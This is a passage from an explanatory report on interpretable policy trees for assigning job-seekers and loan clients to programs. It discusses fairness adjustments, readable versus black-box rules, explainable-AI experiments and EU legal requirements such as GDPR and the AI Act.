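| Moderate gain | 399 | +0.93 | 52% | 65% | 27,246 |
| Strong gain | 196 | +1.97 | 58% | 73% | 28,049 |

In total, 577 people lose about 790 months of work and 595 people gain about 760. Both groups are older than the unaffected majority and earned much less. The adjustment mostly reshuffled courses among people with weak job prospects rather than simply moving gains from men to women, who make up similar shares of both groups. These individual gains and losses are calculated from the forest's own scores, so the true changes are probably smaller.

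An agency can also adjust the features partly, by mixing the original and adjusted values. In the Swiss data, V fell as the weight on the adjusted values rose, while the policy value hardly changed, so there was no reason to adjust only partly. Partial adjustment could make sense where the policy value drops sharply once the weight reaches a certain level.

### Where the rank method falls short

Ranking each feature separately does not make combinations of features independent of the group. Suppose half of the Swiss men and half of the foreign women are over 40, and half of each group have a degree. Ranking has no real effect here, since each feature already has the same distribution in both groups. But if only the older Swiss men and the younger foreign women have degrees, a leaf for people over 40 with a degree contains half of the Swiss men and none of the foreign women. This can happen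 once a tree splits on two features, and it is probably why V stays at 0.087 in the main results.

Bearth and colleagues acknowledge the problem. A known solution is to rank people on the second feature only against members of their group with the same value of the first feature, but those comparisons are hard to estimate without strong assumptions. They recommend trying the simpler adjustments and testing the resulting assignments for independence.

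Another possible repair, which they do not test, is to rank people again within each branch of the tree. Every split would then send the same share of each group to each side, so every leaf would contain the same share of each group in the fitting sample. The search would need new software and would probably be slower.

A second difficulty is that the readable tree splits on gender and nationality first, then applies a separate depth-3 tree to each of the four groups. As a single rule, this has five levels of questions and up to 32 leaves, although an office could print one card per group. In the preferred tree, people under 31 generally take the computer course. Older people take it only if their past earnings exceed a threshold, and otherwise take the vocational course. The age thresholds are similar across groups, but the degree and earnings thresholds differ substantially, most of all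 between Swiss men and foreign women.

A Swiss man and a foreign woman with the same age, degree and earnings can therefore get different programs because of their gender and nationality. Many people would call that discrimination. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, use the term "action fairness" for nearly the opposite requirement, that people who differ only in their group have the same chance of each program. Frauen and colleagues require equal shares but also forbid the policy from using the sensitive attribute. Bearth and colleagues themselves say that such information "must not have a direct effect on the treatment assignment".

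The argument for group-specific thresholds is that equal access requires them when the groups start from different positions. If foreign women earn less, a common earnings threshold sends a larger share of them to one of the courses. An office therefore has to choose between equal thresholds and equal shares, and the law may determine which. For example, the legal bar on assigning people by race or gender in the GAIN program would seem to rule out group-specific thresholds.

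One objection to assigning by lot is that two people with identical records can end up in different programs. Bearth and colleagues accept this in order to combine readable thresholds with equal shares, and note that the assignments may change slightly each time someone runs the tree. An office should draw once per person and record the result, so that a caseworker can't rerun the tree until the preferred program comes up. Because people at a threshold enter programs with known probabilities, their later outcomes also amount to a small randomized experiment that can improve the next set of scores.

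Equal shares can be the wrong goal. A course in the local language helps many foreigners find work but only delays native speakers, so it should not take equal shares of both groups. Bearth and colleagues, who give this example, say that agencies must choose the sensitive attributes and the fairness criterion to suit the task, and that action fairness is most relevant when a program's effect has the same sign in every group. They leave to future research a weaker version that would allow differences between groups arising from legitimately relevant features, such as language skills.

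### Fairness in outcomes

Frauen and colleagues use an invented example to show how much equal treatment can harm the people it is meant to protect. A lender decides which students get a loan, and the outcome is whether their salary later rises (1), stays the same (0) or falls (−1).

| Students | Share of all students | Outcome with loan | Outcome without loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, low grades | 10% | 0 | 1 |
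| Men, low grades | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Women, high grades | 10% | −1 | 1 |
| Men, high grades | 40% | 1 | 0 |

The best rule lends only to men with high grades, and both women and men then average 1. Under action fairness, women and men with the same grades must get the same decision. The best rule of that kind lends to everyone with high grades, which lowers the women's average from 1 to 0 and leaves the men's at 1. (Frauen and colleagues give the women's figures as 2 and 0, because they add the two grade groups instead of averaging them.)

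They then add value fairness, which concerns each group's average outcome. One version, max-min fairness, maximizes the worse-off group's average. It leads to a lot that gives students with high grades a loan with a probability of one third. Women and men both average 0.67. The lot reduces the harm that action fairness did to women, but both groups are worse off than under the original rule, which had already given them equal outcomes.

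Bian and colleagues prove when a rule can satisfy both kinds of fairness exactly, and such a rule usually assigns people by lot. Suppose men and women with the same features must have the same probability p of taking a course. Without the course, men work 2 months more than women, and with it women work 1 month more than men. The expected gap in favour of men is 2(1 − p) − p, which is zero when p is two thirds. If men were ahead both with and without the course, no probability could close the gap. For two groups and one program, a rule that is fair in both senses exists only if the gap reverses or disappears in this way, and then it is essentially unique.

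Such a rule often does not exist, so Bian and colleagues look for rules that cannot become fairer in one sense without becoming less fair in the other, and choose the one with the highest value. In their view, equal admission to a training program is not enough, because lack of transport, care duties or money problems can stop some participants from finishing. Angela Zhou notes in *Optimal and Fair Encouragement Policy Evaluation and Learning* that an assignment is often only a recommendation. Groups differ in how often they follow it, so equal shares of assignments can still lead to unequal access.

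Frauen and colleagues propose a method for real data that uses three neural networks. The first compresses a person's features into a new set of numbers, the second predicts the outcome from those numbers, and the third predicts the sensitive attribute from them. The first network is trained to make the second more accurate and the third less accurate. Any policy based on the new numbers should then be approximately action fair without using the sensitive attribute, but the method is a black box, so the policy could not be written as rules short enough to print on a card.

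In a simulation of 3,000 loan applicants, the best possible action-fair rule had an average value of 1.03, compared with 1.24 for the unrestricted rule. The worse-off group's value fell from 0.74 to 0.01. Adding max-min fairness gave both groups 0.73. Frauen and colleagues write that this improves on the unrestricted rule for the worse-off group, but their results show no improvement (0.73 against 0.74). The other group's value falls from 1.46 to 0.73.

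Imposing action fairness lowered the estimated value much less in the Oregon health insurance data, where the policy aimed to reduce people's medical costs. The correlation between gender and the recommended chance of insurance fell from 0.129 to 0.015, while the estimated value fell from 0.137 to 0.130. The loss evidently depends on how much the best program differs between groups, so the Swiss result is a poor guide to other programs.

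Other methods put the fairness requirement in a different place:

- *Regularizing fairness in optimal policy learning with distributional targets* penalizes a policy if the distribution of outcomes in some group strays too far from the overall optimum. Groups can then enter programs at different rates.
- *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018) uses causal inference to remove the influence of sensitive attributes through routes that the agency considers unfair. Frauen and colleagues object that such methods require exact knowledge of the causal structure, which agencies rarely have.
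- Some trees build fairness into the choice of each split. *Fair Tree Classifier using Strong Demographic Parity* (2021) reviews earlier versions that handle only one yes/no sensitive attribute. These trees classify people from existing labels, so an analyst would have to adapt them to choose programs.
- Viviano and Bradic, whose work Bearth and colleagues discuss, consider only policies that cannot help one group without harming another, and pick the fairest of these. In the loan example this would keep the original rule, since it is the best one for both women and men.

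The most direct option for an agency that wants a readable tree without group-specific thresholds may be to limit the difference between groups during the search. The solver of Jo and colleagues and the STreeD program can both handle such limits, but the search then takes more computing time. The tree would not need to use gender or nationality, but reaching the same V might mean losing more value.

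None of the Swiss fairness results include limits on places, and a limit can create a conflict between equal treatment and better outcomes. In Bian and colleagues' data on 335 applicants to an entrepreneurship program, the best policy was to admit everyone, which treats women and men alike. When they capped admissions at the 179 places actually filled, the best policy treated women and men with the same features very differently. The difference was 0.68 on a scale from 0 (always the same decision) to 1 (always the opposite). Their compromise reduced it to 0.09 and lowered the expected share of students who went on to work in start-ups from 23% to 22%. The Swiss trees avoid most of this conflict because they can send everyone to a course.

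## What a readable rule lets people check

The fairness-adjusted Swiss trees have different earnings thresholds for Swiss men and foreign women. The thresholds are in francs, so people can see the difference and object to it. A forest could treat the two groups just as differently, but nobody would notice by reading its hundreds of trees. An agency that uses a tree accepts a lower policy value in exchange for a rule people can check. How useful that is depends on who wants to check the rule and what they want to check.

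### Readable questions are not reasons

Bearth and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interpretability. Model interpretability concerns the rule's structure, so any short tree has it. Variable interpretability concerns whether the features the rule uses mean anything to the people who apply it. A tree that splits on ranks within groups lacks variable interpretability, so they translate its thresholds back into the original units.

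A tree that Bodory and colleagues learned from the heart-catheter data has the same weakness. It assigns the catheter to patients aged 65 or under whose chance of surviving two months is at most 48%, and to older patients whose chance is at most 40%. A doctor could memorize this rule, but the survival chance comes from a statistical model, so a doctor who wants to know why a patient is at 47% instead of 49% has to examine that model.

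Even a tree with familiar features doesn't explain why a program works. A leaf that assigns people to the computer course doesn't show how much better it is than the next best program, and the scores used to make that choice still come from a forest that nobody can read. If hidden confounding has distorted those scores, the tree won't show it. An office could easily add more to the card, such as each program's average score in the leaf, its standard error and the number of past participants. A caseworker who sees an advantage of 0.1 months with a standard error of 0.6 would know not to insist on the recommended program.

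### Who can check what

A depth-3 tree has at most seven questions, and each person answers no more than three of them. The Swiss forest uses more than 40 features for each person.

| | Depth-3 tree | Black-box scoring policy |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Can find the program by hand and notice a question that doesn't suit the person | Enters the record and reads the result |
| Applicant | Can see which answers led to the program and which corrections would change it | Can correct the record, but can't tell in advance which errors matter |
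| Auditor | Can read every path and list every feature that counts | Has to run the software on many records and compare the results |

The invented office tree first splits people by whether they worked at least 12 of the past 24 months. A job-seeker whose file shows 11 months can see that one missing payslip would change the result. Under a scoring policy, she could still have her file corrected and the office could rerun the software, but she would have to check more than 40 entries without knowing which ones matter.

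An auditor gains the most from being able to read every path. For example, the Belgian depth-4 tree has a leaf for people who became unemployed in December 2014, and anyone who reads the tree can find it. Running a black box on new applicants would never reveal such a pattern, because none of them could meet the condition.

Readers can also catch publishing mistakes. In their text, Bodory and colleagues describe a capped tree for the Oregon health insurance lottery that offers insurance to people over 51 in metropolitan areas. Their list of the tree's rules instead offers it to people over 51 *outside* those areas. One version must be wrong, and an agency that copied that version would make offers to the wrong older people.

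Proxies are harder to spot, because a printed tree shows that past earnings count but not how much they differ between women and men. The auditor also needs the records, and with them can measure the association between program and gender just as well for a black box. In the Swiss data, leaving out gender and nationality made the assignments for the final period less fair, which an auditor could not have learned from the printed tree. The tree helps only by narrowing the search for proxies from more than 40 candidates to three.

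### What a visible threshold costs

Applicants who can see a threshold can try to get across it. In the diagonal example, where a program changes a person's outcome by X1 − X2, the depth-1 tree assigns people with X1 above 0.5 to the program, for an average gain of 0.125 across the population. Suppose everyone between 0.4 and 0.5 manages to appear above the threshold. The program then admits another 10% of the population, who lose an average of 0.05 each, and the overall gain falls by 4%. If everyone between 0.3 and 0.5 does this, the gain falls by 16%.

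A little gaming lowers the policy value only slightly when effects change gradually, because people near the threshold do about equally well either way. It does more harm when places are limited, since each person who games the rule may displace someone who would have gained. Gaming can also harm the person who does it. Someone who turns down a month of work to stay below 12 months gives up employment, which the program was supposed to provide.

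An office could keep its thresholds secret, but then applicants could not check their own assignments, and some would probably work out the thresholds by comparing results.

The other drawback is that nearly identical people get different programs. Bodory and colleagues also learned trees from an experiment in which a South African lender mailed loan offers at random interest rates to 48,852 clients. The trees assign each client a low, medium or high rate to maximize the lender's returns. Under the depth-2 tree, a client in the top two fifths of the income distribution gets the high rate at age 50 and the low rate at 51, a difference that would be hard to defend to a 50-year-old client.

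A black-box rule has jumps like this too, probably more of them, but clients can't see them. With a tree, an office can soften the jump by letting caseworkers choose between the two programs for people within, say, a month or a year of a threshold. If effects change gradually, this should do little harm, for the same reason that a little gaming does little harm.

### Where readability ends

The largest tree for the loan data is a depth-4 tree with a depth-2 tree inside each of its leaves. It could have 64 leaves, and the published list has 58. They form 29 pairs, with the two leaves in each pair under the same final question. In 15 of these pairs, both leaves assign the same interest rate, so the final question does not affect the rate.

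Merging these pairs, and then merging again where the results still match, reduces the tree to 40 leaves without changing anyone's rate. For example, four leaves are for women aged 28 or under, and all four assign the high rate. Another four give the low rate to everyone over 50 in the top two income fifths. Software could easily do this merging before anyone prints the tree. The depth-4 tree from a single exact search has no such pairs.

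Forty leaves are still too many for a card, but an auditor with some patience can read them. For a woman in the top two income fifths without higher education, they give the following rates:

| Age | Interest rate |
|---|---|
| 36–44 | High |
| 45–46 | Low |
| 47–50 | High |
| 51 and over | Low |

It is hard to think of a reason for this pattern. The estimated effects of the rates on one client's returns have an average standard error of around 500 rand, so the tree has probably fitted noise. An auditor can therefore sometimes check a tree that is too long for a caseworker to apply.

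The additional leaves also added little to returns. Average returns were 497 rand under the lender's random offers, 652 with the depth-2 tree, 701 with the depth-4 tree and 717 with the largest. Based on the estimated average effects, offering everyone the best single rate would have returned about 590. Compared with that single rate, the depth-4 tree achieves almost 90% of the largest tree's gain with 16 leaves, and the depth-2 tree achieves about half with four. All of these values come from the forest's own scores, which probably overstate the largest tree's return the most.

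### Other routes to a readable rule

**Rule sets.** *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (Chiu, 2025) uses statements of the form "(A and B) or C" to describe who should be treated. Any tree for a treat-or-not decision can be rewritten this way, but a short rule set may need a deep tree. Suppose an office wants to train people under 50 without a qualification who have either been out of work for a year or recently moved to the region. That takes two rules with three conditions each, or a tree of depth 4. Chiu argues that a search allowing depth-4 trees will also allow unreadable ones with up to 16 leaves.

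The example is a weaker objection to trees than it seems. The office can ask the four questions one at a time and stop as soon as the answer is clear, which makes a tree with only five leaves. The problem comes from measuring complexity by depth, and limiting the number of leaves would solve it.

Chiu's method searches for groups that are both large and strongly affected, with a setting for how much size matters. The agency can then choose among these groups, which could be useful when places are limited. But the method handles only one program at a time, and it searches by a form of trial and error that may miss the best rule set.

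**Sparse linear rules** add up a few features, each multiplied by a weight, and assign treatment to everyone whose total is above zero. *Estimating optimal interpretable individualized treatment regimes from a classification perspective* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty that removes unimportant features. In the paper's simulations, only two of the 20 available features mattered, and the linear rules had a higher value than rules from a causal forest.

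Linear rules do very well on some problems that shallow trees handle poorly. If the effect is a sum of ten features, some with a minus sign, a linear rule can achieve the whole ideal gain, while the best depth-3 tree achieved 51% of it. A shallow tree does better in the earlier example, where a program helps people who are high on exactly one of two yes/no features. A depth-2 tree gains 0.5 per person there, and the best linear rule gains only 0.25.

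Linear rules are also harder to use. An applicant can see that more work experience counts against getting the course, but has to calculate the whole sum to find out whether one more month would matter. People may well misread the total as the probability of benefiting from treatment.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues used their method to choose between the drug galcanezumab and other preventive treatments for 2,190 migraine patients. They report a value of 0.47 if everyone gets galcanezumab and 2.72 for a rule with ten features. But the outcome is whether a patient's headache days fell by enough to count as a response, so a policy's value should be a share between 0 and 1. Because 2.72 is outside that range, readers can't tell from these figures how much the rule improves on giving everyone galcanezumab.

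An analyst can also train a black box first and then fit an ordinary tree to its output. This is quick, but the tree is then fitted to match the black box's choices rather than to maximize policy value. Suppose a leaf contains 60 people for whom the black box estimates that the computer course is better by 0.1 months, and 40 for whom it estimates that the vocational course is better by 2 months. A tree that matches as many choices as possible assigns all 100 to the computer course. A policy tree assigns them all to the vocational course, because that gives up 6 months in total and gains 80.

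*Policy-Oriented Binary Classification*, a paper from the 2026 AISTATS conference on statistics and machine learning, considers agencies that want to target everyone whose probability of some event is above a threshold. It proves that standard prediction trees are suboptimal for this task, including those fitted to copy a black box's predicted probabilities instead of its choices.

An invented example shows why. Suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability of long-term unemployment is x², and an office wants to reach people with a probability above 60%. It should target those with x above 0.77. A prediction tree with one question splits at 0.64, whatever the office's threshold, because that split minimizes its squared error. The average probability above the split is 68%, so the office targets that whole group, including the 13% of the population with x between 0.64 and 0.77,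 who fall below its threshold. The paper proposes taking the threshold into account when choosing the final splits. A policy tree avoids the problem similarly, because its search already accounts for the decision.

Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, pick a few useful rules out of a large collection of trees and give each a new weight. They predicted household income using an American survey of 4,000 people. A single tree with four leaves explained 28% of the variation in new data, 500 trees with 32,000 rules in total explained 55%, and ten extracted rules explained 50%. Much of a black box's complexity can evidently be unnecessary, at least for prediction. To choose between programs, an office would need a list of rules for every program, and a caseworker would have to add up the weights on each list.

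An office can keep the scoring policy and explain its output after the fact. Common tools rank the features by importance or plot how the average score changes with one feature. These summaries can be accurate on average and still mislead. In the example with two yes/no features, both plots would be flat, suggesting that neither feature matters, even though together they determine the score.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

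*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two randomized experiments with people doing their usual kind of work. In one, workers at a Siemens factory each checked 200 images of electronic products for defects. In the other, 113 American radiologists each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw an AI system's score for each image, and some participants in each experiment, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the areas that influenced the score. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on images with a problem and the accuracy on images without one.

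| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Factory workers: followed correct predictions | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Factory workers: overruled wrong predictions | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Radiologists: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Radiologists: followed correct predictions | 72.4% | 82.1% | – |
| Radiologists: overruled wrong predictions | 57.7% | 50.8% | – |

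The heatmaps improved accuracy in both groups without slowing people down. With only the score, both groups did worse than the AI system would have done alone, so people who can't see the basis for advice may make worse decisions by overruling it.

Bearth and colleagues cite this study as evidence that transparency helps experts both accept good advice and reject bad advice, but it did so only for the factory workers. Heatmaps made the radiologists more likely to accept advice even when it was wrong, and their accuracy rose only because they also accepted more of the good advice.

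These results may not apply well to policy trees. A heatmap marks a spot on an image, and the worker can look there to see whether a component is missing. A caseworker can check that the tree was applied correctly, but can't tell by looking at a job-seeker how many months she would work after each course.

No published study appears to test policy trees with caseworkers. The policy values in the Swiss, Belgian and German studies all assume that everyone enters the assigned program. If caseworkers overruled the tree at random, the gain would shrink in proportion to how often they did so. They could increase the gain only if they knew something useful that the records don't contain. There is little reason to expect that in Flanders, where caseworkers' own assignments did no better than chance.

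Experiments with other kinds of advice show that such a test is feasible. *Better Together* (2025) describes a trial that randomly gave child-protection teams access to an algorithm's score. The workers wrote the score down in at least 73% of the cases where they had it, which shows that they looked at it but not that they followed it.

*A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) describes a French experiment from June 2023 in which 30,973 job-seekers received recommended vacancies. The experiment randomized whether the vacancies came with no further information, with personalized scores or with one of two kinds of explanation. An employment service could use the same method to compare a printed tree, a bare recommendation and a recommendation with an explanation, measuring how often caseworkers follow each one and how long people work afterwards.

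An agency can also test a rule that nobody can read. Between 2020 and 2023, the Swiss migration authority randomly assigned each refugee case either to the canton an algorithm recommended or to a randomly selected one. Each group had its own copy of the quotas, so the groups never competed for places. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) reports that the algorithm increased employment. A trial like this is much better evidence that a rule works than reading the rule. But it takes years, and it doesn't help a particular refugee contest a placement.

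### The Austrian job-seeker system

Austria's employment service, the AMS, planned to introduce an algorithm nationwide in January 2021. A 2023 ruling by the country's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (*Ro 2021/04/0010-11*), describes how it worked. The system calculated a person's chance of being employed for a certain number of days within a given period. It used age group, gender, nationality group, education, health impairments, care duties, occupation, earlier career, the regional labor market and the length of the current case. It then sorted people into groups with high, medium or low prospects.

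The middle group was to get the most support, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. Like a prediction tree, the Austrian system sorted people by their prospects instead of by how much a program would help them. In Flanders, recent immigrants who spoke little Dutch gained the most from training, and a rule like the Austrian one could easily have placed many of them in the low group.

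Advisers had to use the result as a starting point, discuss it with the job-seeker and record any disagreement. They made the final decision and could consider motivation, debts, addiction or housing, which the system left out.

The data protection authority banned the system in August 2020. It held that no law specifically allowed this kind of profiling, and that advisers with little time might adopt the result without question, which would make the decision automated in practice. The calculation was an ordinary regression with a short list of inputs, and the authority did not object that it was impossible to understand. A lower court overturned the ban in December 2020, and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set that judgment aside three years later.

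The lower court heard the case again and annulled the ban in September 2025. *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), from the EU agency Eurofound, reports that the court found the advisers kept full authority to decide and could override the system. Eurofound adds that the ruling supports "continued use" of the system, but VOL.AT reports that the AMS had to delete everything in 2020, losing work worth about €2.5 million, and will not revive the project.

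A policy tree would have faced the same two objections. An agency that plans to use one needs a clear legal basis and evidence of how often its caseworkers depart from the tree.

### What EU law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A national law can allow such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. Article 15 entitles people subject to these decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

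Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened these rights. In December 2023, the court held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. An office therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having a caseworker sign the form.

In February 2025 the court ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

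A policy tree makes that kind of explanation easy. The office can write: "You worked 11 of the past 24 months and have no vocational qualification, so we assigned you to the vocational course. If you had a qualification, we would have assigned you to the job-search workshop." With a scoring policy, the office would have to search for changes that alter the result, and there may be many of them.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (2024) adds a right to an explanation of decisions that have serious adverse effects and rest on certain "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. The person affected can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Some training courses may not count as essential services, and a card that a caseworker applies by hand may not count as an AI system.

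The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this right and for most duties on such systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for this category, so an office should check the amended text for the current date. Neither law applies directly to Swiss employment offices, where researchers have tested policy trees most thoroughly.
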